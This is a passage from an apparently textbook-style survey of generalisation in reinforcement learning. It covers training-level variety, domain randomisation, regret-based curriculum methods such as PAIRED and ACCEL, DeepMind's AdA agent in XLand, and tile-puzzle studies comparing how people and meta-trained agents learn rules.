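The range of training environments limits what both ordinary and meta-trained agents can handle, so the most direct remedy is to widen that range.

### Why variety helps

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and earns 1 point for opening the correct one. The correct door always has a handle, and the other never does. In a fraction q of the training levels, a lamp hangs above the correct door, and in the rest it hangs above the other. A policy that picks the door with the handle averages 1 point, while one that picks the door under the lamp averages q. When q = 1, both policies earn the same. When q = 0.5, following the lamp is no better than tossing a coin, so the agent can do well only by using the handle. A cue that varies independently of the reward stops being useful, so the policy has to rely on cues whose relation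 to the reward stays constant.

Recognising a level can also mislead an agent. An agent that plays the same hundred levels thousands of times can identify each one by some detail of its background and repeat the moves that worked there before. This strategy earns full reward in training but fails on any new level. If every training attempt takes place on a new level, the agent can't use this strategy because it has never seen the level before.

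Variety helps only if it separates the false cue from the true one. The CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far end didn't do this. Variety also can't teach what no training task contains. An agent that has opened a thousand kinds of unlocked door has never been rewarded for picking up a key. Skills it learned for other purposes may help with a locked door, but its training doesn't ensure this.

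### How many levels does an agent need?

In CoinRun, a program generates the levels, so researchers can choose how many an agent trains on. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* compared training sets of different sizes, with 256 million training steps on each. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by agents with a small network and by agents with a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
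|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| A new one each time | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents in the last row played about 2 million levels. If they had spread the same number of attempts over 100 levels, they would have played each one about 20,000 times.

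For the small network, the gap in performance between training levels and new ones shrank from 33 points to under 2 as the training set grew from 100 levels to 16,000. About a third of that change came from worse performance on the training levels, because a small network can memorise 100 levels but struggles to learn a policy that works on 16,000. The deeper network's performance on the training levels fell very little. Witty and colleagues found that smaller networks generalised somewhat better on Amidar, where every training game began the same way, so the best network size seems to depend on how varied the training is.

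The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game from the same study, the agent saw only the cells around it. It solved 68% of new mazes after training on 1,000 mazes, 87% after 16,000 and 99% after 128,000.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to Procgen's 16 games, with between 100 and 100,000 training levels. Agents began to generalise at 500 to 1,000 levels, according to OpenAI's summary, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), but needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap. The usual test, which *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses, has 200 training levels, so it measures how well an agent generalises from deliberately little variety.

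In many of the games, adding levels beyond a certain point also raised scores on the training levels themselves. In a version of CoinRun with coins scattered over platforms, average training scores fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with about 410,000, although the total amount of training was the same. Scores on new levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.2. The researchers explain that a large set contains levels of every difficulty, and what an agent learns on the easy ones helps it with the hard ones.

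Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, much as in an Atari game. An agent moved on when it finished a level and went back to the first when it failed. In most games, it became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agent had learned almost nothing that applied to other levels.

These experiments draw training and test levels from the same generator. The choice of generator may matter as much as the number of levels, but *Beyond Specialization* (2026) points out that researchers had not systematically studied how that choice affects navigation agents.

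### Randomising a robot's simulator

Engineers often train robots in simulation because practice on a real robot is slow and can damage it. But a simulator never matches the real friction, weights and lighting exactly, and a policy can come to depend on the simulated values. Domain randomisation draws new values for these quantities at the start of each attempt. If the ranges are wide enough, the real robot's conditions fall within the variation the policy was trained on.

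The designer has to choose which quantities to vary and by how much. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) adds that a policy that performs well on average can still fail on a particular difficult combination of values.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes an early case in which wider randomisation also produced learning within an attempt. OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. The researchers started with a single setting for each quantity, such as the size of the cube, and widened the range automatically when the policy did well at its edges. The policy had a memory, and when the researchers erased it partway through a simulated attempt, the hand turned the cube more slowly for a while and then recovered, even though the network's weights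 were fixed.

Wide ranges encourage this. If cubes differ only slightly in how slippery they are, one compromise grip works for all of them, but if they differ a lot, no single grip does, and the agent earns more reward by noticing how the cube moves and adjusting. The cube stays equally slippery throughout the attempt, so what the agent finds out in the first few seconds remains useful. Each attempt is then like a short session of meta-RL on a task with hidden properties, although the designers only set out to make the policy robust.

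### Which levels should an agent practise on?

Random sampling can waste much of the training. A program that drops blocks at random on a grid, for example, will hardly ever build a maze with long corridors. The alternative is to choose levels according to how the agent is doing. Suppose there are three levels to choose from:

| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
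| Nearly mastered | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Half-learned | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selecting the level with the highest regret trains the agent on the half-learned level, where it has the most to gain, instead of the unsolvable one, which has the lowest return but can teach it nothing.

Dennis and colleagues saw the first problem in a simulated hopping robot. They trained a second network, called an adversary, to minimise the robot's return by pushing on its joints. Once they stopped limiting the strength of the pushes, the robot's return fell to zero and stayed there. An adversary trained to maximise regret kept the task feasible.

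Regret also comes with a guarantee. Suppose that success earns 1 and failure 0, and that some policy succeeds on every solvable level. Its highest regret on any level is 0. A policy that always fails on even one solvable level has a regret of 1 there. The policy that minimises the highest regret,

min over policies π of (max over levels of regret(π, level)),

therefore succeeds wherever success is possible. Maximising the average return gives no such assurance, because one rare level barely affects the average. Dennis and colleagues prove a more general version. They treat training as a game in which a teacher picks levels to raise the agent's regret and the agent tries to lower it. The guarantee holds if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, but training may never get there. It also covers only the levels that the teacher can produce.

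### Replaying, generating and editing levels

In practice nobody knows the best possible return on most levels, so the methods below use substitutes.

Prioritised level replay, which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) introduced in a paper of the same name, sends the agent back to levels from which it still seems to have something to learn:

1. At the start of an attempt, decide at random whether to play a new level or replay an old one.
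2. Play the level and train on the experience as usual.
3. Give the level a score, based on how far the agent's predictions of its return were from what followed.
4. When replaying, favour levels with high scores, but also those that the agent hasn't played for a long time.

Prediction errors are a useful score because they are small both on mastered levels and on hopeless ones. Treat the agent's returns in the example above as success rates, and suppose that it predicts them accurately at the start of each attempt. On the half-learned level it predicts 0.4. It is wrong by 0.6 when it succeeds, which happens 40% of the time, and by 0.4 when it fails, so the average error is

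0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

The same calculation gives 0.095 for the nearly mastered level and 0 for the unsolvable one. The half-learned level again ranks first, but this calculation doesn't use the best possible return.

The probability of replaying a level combines the two considerations in step 4:

P = (1 − ρ) × P_score + ρ × P_stale.

P_stale grows with the time since the agent last played the level, because an old score was measured under a policy that has since changed. On Procgen, ρ was 0.1, and P_score fell so steeply with rank that the second-ranked level had 1/1,024 the weight of the first. The method helped only when it used both terms.

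With 200 training levels per game, replay raised the average return on new Procgen levels by 28% compared with random selection. The improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games, and its size varied widely. In BigFish, the return rose from 3.7 to 10.9, while in Maze it stayed at 5.5. Combining replay with a method that alters the training images raised the average by 76%. The choice of levels can also matter more than their number. Jiang and colleagues found that, in a grid world with doors, keys and obstacles, agents that replayed levels from a set of 6,000 did better on new levels than agents that sampled at random from about 4 billion.

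Level replay only selects levels, whereas PAIRED, proposed by Dennis and colleagues, trains a network to build them. PAIRED needs two agents. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to train, and the antagonist's returns are used in place of the best possible returns.

1. The generator builds a level by placing the agent, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time.
2. Both agents play the level several times.
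3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the protagonist to lower this estimate, and the antagonist and the generator to raise it.

The generator's reward is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. If those are 0.9 and 0.3, the reward is 0.6. An unsolvable level gives the generator no reward, because both agents score 0. If the agents get higher returns for faster solutions, the generator gets the most reward from the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the generator has to build harder levels.

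The protagonist solved a human-designed maze called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder human-designed maze in 18%. Agents trained on random levels solved neither, and agents trained against a generator that was trained to minimise their return solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts.

PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how well its antagonist plays. If both agents fail on a solvable level, the estimated regret is 0, even though the true regret may be 1. The generator is also hard to train, because it places dozens of blocks before it receives any reward. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) notes that the generator adapts slowly, while level replay can switch quickly between levels it already has. The paper also extends PAIRED's guarantee to replay, provided that the agent trains only on replayed levels and plays new ones just to score them. *Stabilizing Unsupervised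 Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that later changes, such as rewarding the networks for more varied behaviour, brought PAIRED's results close to those of replay methods.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes ACCEL, a method that combines replay with small random edits. In the paper's mazes, ACCEL starts with empty rooms. After the agent trains on a level with high estimated regret, ACCEL makes a few changes to that level, such as adding a block or moving the goal. The agent then plays the edited level without training on it, and ACCEL keeps the edited level if its estimated regret is high enough. This works if small edits usually change regret only slightly, so that edited versions of a useful level are often useful too. Over many rounds, the empty rooms turn into complicated mazes without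 anyone specifying what a difficult maze looks like.

The researchers then tested the agents on mazes of 51 by 51 squares, where an attempt could last ten times as long as in training. ACCEL's agents solved 53% of the mazes and those trained with level replay solved 25%, while every other method failed. The successful agents had learned to roughly follow the left-hand wall, which works in mazes of this type whatever their size.

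A second test, with a simulated two-legged walker, shows the limits of variety. In one version, the training levels contained stumps, pits and rough ground, but never stairs. ACCEL's agents solved 44% of test levels with stumps, 61% with pits and 73% with rough ground, but only 12% with stairs. Replay-trained agents solved 2% of the levels with stairs, so a better choice of familiar obstacles may have helped a little with an unfamiliar one. Stairs may simply be harder than the other obstacles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of novelty. The same ACCEL agents solved only 12% of levels in which all three familiar obstacles were extreme.

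### Do the estimates measure regret?

Later versions of level replay use two common estimates of regret. One averages the agent's prediction errors, counting only those where the outcome was better than predicted. The other subtracts the predicted return from the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level. Both depend on the agent's predictions. If an agent always solves a level, for a return of 1, but predicts only 0.5, the second estimate is 0.5, although the true regret is 0. The same estimate is about 0 for a solvable level that the agent has never solved, where the true regret is 1.

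In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in practice. They used a simulated robot that navigates with a laser rangefinder, and chose 2,500 levels spread evenly by success rate, from never solved to always solved. The estimate based on the highest return rose slightly with the success rate but did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn. The estimate based on positive errors was only weakly related to what the agent could learn, and was so noisy that it often favoured mastered levels. The researchers suspect that the robot saw too little of its surroundings to predict its return well.

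They suggest scoring a level by its learnability,

p(1 − p),

where p is the share of attempts in which the agent solves it. This gives 0.0475 for the nearly mastered level in the earlier example, 0.24 for the half-learned one and 0 for the unsolvable one. It is also half of the average prediction error calculated above, so under ideal conditions the original replay score would rank levels in the same order. The difference is that p comes from playing the level repeatedly instead of from the agent's predictions. By default, the method tries 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 most learnable, and for the next 50 updates draws half of its training levels from these and half at random.

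Agents trained on levels chosen for learnability did better than those trained with replay, ACCEL or random levels when each agent was judged on its own worst levels out of 10,000 random, solvable ones. When averaged over all the robot's levels, however, the methods performed about equally well. Careful selection therefore mattered mainly on difficult levels, where an average hides the difference.

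Regret itself still worked as a measure for choosing levels. In the robot task, the researchers could check which levels were solvable, so they could calculate something close to true regret. Agents trained with this measure did about as well as those trained by learnability. The two measures differ on solvable levels that the agent never solves, which have a regret of 1 and a learnability of 0, but this difference did no visible harm here. A rule similar to learnability is also used to train language-model agents. *Rufus-Air* (2026), for instance, leaves out tasks that the current model solves reliably or never solves.

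Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found that learnability also has a weakness in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They added a key and a locked door to random grid mazes. In most of these mazes the agent could reach the goal without the key, and only a few taught it to unlock doors. On test mazes that required the key, agents trained on mazes selected by learnability did poorly, and agents trained using level replay with the two older estimates did very badly.

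Their own estimate compares the highest return the agent expected during an attempt with the return it received. If the highest expected return was 0.8 and the agent received 0, the estimated regret is about 0.8. Overconfident predictions could make an unsolvable level look useful for training, so the method gives a score of 0 to any level the agent has never solved. This also excludes solvable levels that are still too hard for the agent.

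Mead and colleagues combined this estimate with a generator that builds each level while the agent explores it. The generator gets feedback on each part of the level instead of one reward at the end. Its advantage over replay and ACCEL grew as the training mazes got larger, because random sampling rarely produces a large maze that requires the key. Training took about four times as long, and the tests were still small, hand-designed grids.

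### Faster simulators and generated worlds

All of these methods need huge numbers of attempts. Rutherford and colleagues report that simulators that run on graphics processors cut training times by factors of hundreds or thousands. Running a single game such as Breakout faster adds no variety, but the extra speed makes it practical to train on millions of different tasks.

*Kinetix* (2024) used this speed to train one agent on tens of millions of randomly generated 2D physics tasks. The tasks share a few building blocks, such as shapes, joints, motors and thrusters, and the goal of bringing certain shapes together while keeping others apart. The agent could solve, at the first attempt, some tasks designed by people. With further training on a particular task, it did better than agents that started from scratch, including on some tasks that those agents couldn't learn at all. Its training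 tasks vary far more than the levels of one game, but they all use the same physics engine and the same kind of goal.

Evidence of transfer comes from testing agents, not from counting the tasks in a collection. One benchmark in XLand-MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds similar in spirit to the worlds used to train AdA, has 3 million sets of rules, but that is only the number of tasks available. Rutherford and colleagues tested agents on sampled rule sets and found that selecting training tasks by learnability worked better than replay or random selection. According to *Beyond Specialization*, training on 10,000 houses from ProcTHOR, a program that generates simulated homes, gave the best results of the time on several benchmarks for agents that navigate and handle objects.

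Procedural generators vary only what their designers thought to vary. *PlayTrain* (2026) makes this criticism and uses language models to write complete games as JavaScript programs. Each new program can change the rules as well as the layout, and rules are the hardest thing for older generators to change. PlayTrain's contribution is to run these games fast enough for reinforcement learning, but neither its speed nor the number of games shows that agents transfer better. Language models may also keep reusing conventions from existing games, so a large set of programs could contain far fewer distinct ideas. Developers also generate software environments for language-model agents. *Agent-World* (2026), for example, reports better results as these environments become more diverse.

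A learned world simulator replaces the game's program with a neural network that predicts what the agent will see after each action. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates such interactive worlds from written descriptions. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an early test with an agent built on the company's Gemini model. The agent practised in Genie 3's urban worlds on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Another Gemini-based model scored its attempts, and the agent trained on the scored attempts. It then did better than before on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes and included finding a red mushroom.

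These results measure transfer to held-out tasks, but those tasks were only modestly different from the training tasks. Most of the tasks involved navigation, and the same simulator produced the training and test worlds. Varying the scenery doesn't remove an error that the simulator makes in every world, so an agent can learn to rely on that error, just as CoinRun agents relied on the coin's position, and only tests outside the simulator can reveal this.

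Training a simulator in one area can also improve it in others. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how software will respond to an agent's actions. After reinforcement learning on command-line data alone, its score on command-line tasks rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose in three areas left out of that training, for example from 20.2 to 32.0 on web search. These scores measure how well the model simulates an environment, not how well an agent trained in the simulation would do in a real environment.

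## Do meta-trained agents learn new tasks as people do?

DeepMind combined meta-learning with varied training environments in its Adaptive Agent (AdA), which it trained by meta-RL on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. It found that AdA improved at new tasks about as quickly as people did over the same small number of attempts. Other researchers gave the same puzzles to people and to much smaller meta-trained agents, and found signs that the agents solved them differently from people. Both findings can be true, because two learners can improve at the same speed while learning different things.

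### A world with hidden rules

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained the agent AdA in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world of uneven terrain and simple objects such as cubes, spheres and pyramids. AdA sees this world in first person, as a low-resolution image. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and the agent earns reward for as long as it meets the goal. An attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, so meeting the goal sooner earns more reward.

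Most tasks also have production rules, each with a condition and a list of products. When the condition is met, the objects it mentions vanish and the products appear. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube that come within a metre of each other might turn into a purple cube. XLand can hide some or all of these rules from the player.

In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world contains none at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube when the player brings the right objects together. Another destroys objects the player needs, which makes the attempt unwinnable. The world resets after each attempt, but the agent keeps its memory. When AdA had only one or two attempts, it tried different combinations and either found the solution or made the attempt unwinnable. With more attempts, it went to the right objects sooner and combined them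 more efficiently. In the last of eight attempts, it scored almost as well as a copy of AdA that had trained further on the test tasks.

The possible goals and rules allow more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. Bauer and colleagues sampled their 25 billion tasks in advance by combining 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games, each consisting of a goal and its rules. A program made each game by picking a goal and adding a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in order. It then added irrelevant objects and dead-end rules, so an agent that combined everything it found would often ruin its chances of reaching the goal.

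### How AdA was built

AdA's training follows the RL² method, with sessions of one to six attempts at the same task. Its memory is a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores results of earlier computations and reuses them later. This memory covers about the last 1,800 steps, or four minutes of play, which is enough for six of the longest attempts.

The developers chose training tasks with a version of prioritised level replay, which kept a store of 1,000 tasks. They adapted it to meta-RL by scoring each task only on the agent's prediction errors in the last attempt of a session. A large error in the last attempt suggests that the agent has failed to work something out, whereas one in the first attempt may just mean that it is still exploring. The selected tasks grew more complex as training went on, although the method doesn't measure complexity.

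AdA also had a teacher, a smaller network that had already trained for 25 billion steps. For its first four billion steps, AdA was trained to imitate the teacher's choices of action as well as to earn more reward. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which is at least a century of continuous play. Training both networks took about five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised processors, and AdA was still improving at the end.

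### Thirty tasks, one hundred people

AdA scored higher in longer sessions on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. To compare AdA with people, the developers designed 30 more tasks by hand to cover situations that people find intuitive. They recruited 100 players, who first did 23 practice tasks to get used to the controls and to how XLand works.

Experimenters can wipe AdA's memory so that it starts a task afresh, but people remember the tasks they have tried, so each player met each task in only one session. A session had one, two, three, five or eight attempts, and there were about 19 human sessions for each combination of task and session length. The score for a session was the reward in its last attempt.

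Both AdA and the players did better in longer sessions. On most tasks, AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's, especially over the first few attempts. This is the evidence for describing AdA's learning as "human-timescale adaptation". Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, also describe AdA's performance at the first attempt as human-like, but the scoring makes it hard to compare AdA's level of skill with people's.

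To combine tasks with different maximum rewards, Bauer and colleagues calculated

score = reward in the last attempt / best last-attempt reward of a fine-tuned AdA,

where the fine-tuned AdA had trained further on the 30 tasks themselves. A score of 1 therefore means as good as a specialised AdA, which may be well short of the best possible. This is a poor yardstick for tasks that even the fine-tuned agent failed. The comparison also uses the median over tasks, which conceals how far ahead people were on the few tasks that only they could solve.

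The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. To allow for this, a second comparison divides each group's scores by that group's maximum. If people's median rose from 0.3 to 0.6 and AdA's from 0.45 to 0.9, both would rise from 0.5 to 1 after the division. The adjusted curves can show that two groups improve at a similar rate, but not that they play equally well.

People and AdA also came to the tasks with different preparation. AdA had a century of practice in XLand but no other experience. People had 23 practice tasks and a lifetime in a world where objects fall, roll and block the view. They also saw a much sharper picture and had unlimited time to read the goal and any visible rules before each attempt. The result shows how fast a thoroughly prepared agent adapts within the world it trained in, but not that AdA would need as little preparation as a person in a different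 world.

AdA receives the number of attempts remaining, yet it scored the same in its first attempt whether it had one attempt or eight. A Bayes-optimal agent with eight attempts might give up some reward in the first to gather information for the rest. Bauer and colleagues suggest that doing so may not increase total reward in XLand, or that training may have discouraged this by counting the reward from every attempt and discounting later rewards.

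### Tasks that AdA couldn't learn

People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player has to push them with a third object. AdA failed this task, and its training tasks had almost never required using one object to move another. When all the rules were visible, AdA solved a task that people didn't, Small Workstation, in which eight objects lie close together on a high plateau and a clumsy push sends them over the edge. People probably failed because the task demands such fine control. Hoppmann and Scholz point out that there were also tasks that neither could solve.

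More attempts didn't help AdA with Spacer Tool, and neither did a demonstration. In tests on six tasks, a skilled person controlled the agent for the first attempt while AdA's memory recorded what happened. AdA then performed almost perfectly on two of the tasks, but it still failed on Spacer Tool and on a similar task in which the player has to transform an object to carry it safely. Bauer and colleagues conclude that these tasks may lie too far outside the training distribution.

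The length of the training sessions also limited how long agents kept improving. Agents trained on at most six attempts stopped improving after about 13. When the developers raised the maximum to 24 attempts and lengthened the memory to match, agents kept improving in sessions of more than half an hour. Longer memory alone made no difference, because nothing in training had rewarded the agent for using it.

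### Which ingredients mattered?

Bauer and colleagues retrained AdA, changing one ingredient at a time. They usually trained only one agent per version, but when they trained five as a check, the results varied little between runs.

Memory made the largest qualitative difference. An ordinary recurrent network of the same total size failed to adapt in XLand. Adding attention to it, which lets the network look up specific past moments, recovered most of Transformer-XL's performance. This lookup therefore seems to matter more than the rest of the transformer's design.

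Selecting the training tasks helped agents on both their first attempt and later ones. Agents trained on uniformly drawn tasks did much worse than agents trained with either of two selection methods. The simpler method kept a task only if the agent did neither too well nor too badly on it and its results clearly differed from those of a policy that stood still. The other method, level replay, did better than this filter, particularly in long sessions.

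Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on a pool of 200 million. The gain was greater for the larger of the two networks tested, which suggests that a large network can overfit even 200 million tasks. The variety of the tasks also seemed to matter. In another experiment, the developers kept the number of tasks about the same but replaced the varied landscapes with a single empty room and varied only where the objects started. Beyond a certain size, larger networks did worse in this setting, whereas they kept improving in varied landscapes. The two sets of agents had different teachers, so the landscape may not account for the whole difference.

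The teacher was essential for large networks. Without a teacher, a network with 265 million parameters in its transformer did worse than one with 23 million, but it did clearly better when it had one.

Most of these experiments tested agents on new tasks from the same generator that produced the training tasks, so they show what improves learning within XLand but give little evidence about problems such as Spacer Tool.

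### After AdA

Few researchers had the computing power to repeat this work. *XLand-100B* (2024) explains that most meta-RL studies had used either very simple tasks or small collections of hard ones, because training on many different tasks takes so much computation. The open-source grid worlds of *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) need less computation. They have hidden rules and goals like XLand's but run at millions of steps a second. *XLand-100B* added a large ready-made dataset from these grid worlds for training agents to learn in context.

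Other researchers worked on the agents themselves. Hoppmann and Scholz describe AMAGO, a transformer agent that can learn from stored experience and needs only a new input stage to move to a different kind of environment. Two other designs, HTrMRL and ECET, compare whole attempts as well as single moments, which lets them learn from less data with smaller models. It is hard to tell how much progress these agents represent, since the studies use different benchmarks and often different measures.

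The tests have also stayed narrow. *METTA* (October 2026) evaluates its agent on simulated locomotion, mazes and Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm. Some of the Meta-World tests use families of tasks that the agent never met in training, which is harder than handling new examples of familiar families. But the paper compares the agent with earlier algorithms, including RL² and AMAGO, and not with people.

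### Rules or patterns?

A meta-trained agent that does well on new tasks has learned something that the tasks share, but we can't tell what from its score. To find out, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) designed a puzzle, described in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*. The player sees a seven-by-seven grid of tiles, with one red tile showing and the rest covered. Clicking a covered tile reveals it as red or blue, and the aim is to find all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. Each board is a separate task, played once, and the player learns it by working out its pattern from the tiles revealed so far.

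The red tiles form a chain, a tree or a loop. A program builds each shape from one tile by applying a simple rule, then repeating it with a probability of one half each time. The rule for a chain adds a tile at both ends of a straight line. Suppose a player has worked out that the board is a chain and has found three red tiles in a row. If the game hasn't ended, the remaining red tiles must be at the two ends. A player who knows only that red tiles tend to have red neighbours would also waste clicks above and below the line.

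Both players could do reasonably well on new boards, since any board that follows the rules also has the patterns that the rules produce. A test on held-out boards therefore can't distinguish them, for the same reason that ordinary games of Pong can't show whether an agent follows the ball or the opponent's paddle. The researchers needed boards with the same patterns but without the rules, and made them as follows:

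1. Train a small network on rule-built boards to predict the colour of one hidden tile from the other 48. The network was right about 99% of the time.
2. Start with a board of random colours.
3. Hide one tile, ask the network how likely it is to be red given the others, and recolour it at random with that probability.
4. Do the same for every other tile, and go over the whole board 20 times.

The control boards matched the originals in the balance of red and blue tiles, and in how often two neighbouring tiles or three consecutive tiles had the same colour. But they looked like slightly flawed chains, trees and loops.

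Fifty people took part, 25 with each kind of board, and each person played 24 boards without any training. The agents were recurrent networks trained for a million games, with separate agents for each kind of board. People uncovered fewer blue tiles on the rule-built boards than on the controls. The agents uncovered fewer on the controls, although people did better than the agents on both kinds of board.

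People did better overall because the agents' networks had no built-in information about which tiles were next to each other. The agents did no better than a program that clicked at random beside known red tiles. When the researchers gave the network a layer that processes neighbouring tiles together, the agent did better than people on the control boards but still worse on the rule-built ones. Its remaining difficulty was therefore specific to boards where knowing the rule helps.

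Changes in performance within each game support the same conclusion. On rule-built boards, people found red tiles more often in the second half of a game than in the first, as expected if they identified the shape and then followed it. The original agents showed this improvement only on the control boards.

### Eight more rules

Three shapes are a small sample, so Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, repeated the comparison with eight kinds of rule. In one, a random pattern appears twice on the board. Others produce rectangles, pyramids, zigzags or symmetrical shapes. The study had 800 participants, 50 for each kind of board and each set of controls. The measure compared each player with the program that clicks beside known red tiles:

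z = (player's blue tiles − program's average) / program's standard deviation.

If the program uncovers 10 blue tiles on average, with a standard deviation of 2, a player who uncovers 6 scores −2, and lower scores are better.

Averaged over the eight rules, people again did better on the rule-built boards than on the controls, while agents did the reverse. People beat the agents on the rule-built boards for every rule except crosses. Agents beat people on the controls for seven of the eight rules, but their overall lead was not statistically significant. Three other kinds of network, including a transformer, also did better on the controls than on the rule-built boards overall.

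Individual rules didn't always follow the trend. Agents did better on real rectangles and crosses than on the imitations, so networks can learn some rules, or something close to them. People did not benefit significantly from symmetry, perhaps because it is hard to spot on a mostly covered board. The controls for symmetry and pyramids also differed measurably from the originals in some of the statistics they were meant to match.

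The most direct evidence of what the agents had learned comes from a test in which Kumar and colleagues gave control boards to agents trained only on rule-built boards, for the rules where agents and people differed most. An agent that relied on the rule should do worse when the rule no longer holds, but these agents did about as well as before, and for some rules better. Their mistakes were also consistent with not relying on the rule. On one half-revealed pyramid, for example, an agent clicked below the base, where the rule allows no red tiles, while most people filled in the base.

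A neural network generated the control boards, so they may suit other neural networks for reasons unrelated to rules. The 2020 study notes that networks learned such boards more easily. This objection weakens the evidence from agents' higher scores on the controls, but it can't explain why an agent would click below the base of a pyramid. The evidence is also limited to small networks, each trained on one narrow family of boards. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether a much richer training environment would teach such networks to use rules.

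The tile-puzzle results complicate the common hope that meta-learning can give models a human-like preference for simplicity. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) calls meta-learning an ideal tool for this, since researchers can easily generate training tasks from simple rules. The tile puzzles used for training came from simple rules, but the agents mostly learned something other than those rules.

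### Teaching with descriptions and programs

Agents might learn the rule if training favoured representing it. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, tested this on smaller, four-by-four boards. This time the boards came from people. Each participant saw a board with one tile covered and guessed that tile's colour, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the board. The next participant saw the resulting board with a different tile covered. After many rounds, the boards reflected the patterns that people expect. A network that imitated these boards generated the control boards.

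Other participants then described the 500 most common boards in words. A language model turned each description into a list of numbers, and the agents had to predict those numbers while they played. Training minimised

L = L_RL + c × L_description,

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, L_description measures the error in the predicted numbers, and c sets how much that error counts. The agents never received the descriptions as input, so they played the test boards without help.

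The researchers compared these agents with others that had to predict something else about the board.

| What the agent also had to predict | Boards on which it did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | controls |
| Human descriptions | human-made boards |
| Automatic descriptions listing every red tile | controls |
| The colours of the board itself | no significant difference |
| Programs that draw the board with basic moves only | no significant difference |
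| Programs that can also use learned subroutines | human-made boards |

Only two of the targets led agents to show the same pattern of scores as people, and both describe boards compactly. A person may write "U shape" where the automatic description lists every tile. A program can store the same shape as a subroutine and reuse it. Boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs when the programs could use subroutines.

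Human descriptions raised the agents' scores on human-made boards and lowered them on the controls. Extra information about the board should have helped with both, as the automatic descriptions did, so the human descriptions seem to have changed which patterns the agents looked for. It is less clear whether the agents now used rules, because the study didn't examine their choices as the pyramid test did. The method also depends on people describing hundreds of boards, which would take a lot of work in a larger world.

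Researchers can test language models in a different way, by asking them to state the rule they inferred. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) did this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. When the puzzles were presented as images, OpenAI's o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of cases but produced the right grid in only 29.2%. A score can therefore understate, as well as overstate, what a system has grasped. But the models relied on the intended ideas considerably less often than people did, and tended to describe individual cells and rows rather than objects.

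### Would AdA pass the same test?

The tile experiments measure what agents learn but not how fast they improve over repeated attempts, because each player sees each board only once. The AdA experiments do measure that speed, though they mostly leave open what the agent learns. One pair of AdA tasks comes close to a matched control. In both tasks, the agent can see a cube from the starting point but loses sight of it as it moves, and the path then forks. The layouts are identical, but the goal is a yellow cube on the right in one task and a black cube on the left in the other. When it had few attempts, AdA did worse with the yellow cube. Bauer and colleagues infer that training had made it prefer black cubes or left turns. After a demonstration, AdA took the correct path.

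AdA clearly learns something about each new task. The rules in XLand are hidden and vary so widely that no fixed routine would explain its progress. But each attempt starts from the same state, except for the direction the agent faces, so an agent that has made a black cube once could repeat its route to the same two places without having learned which objects react with each other. AdA seems to depend at least partly on this kind of recall. After demonstrations of Small Workstation, it knocked objects out of position, which put it in situations the demonstration hadn't included, and it did no better than without help.

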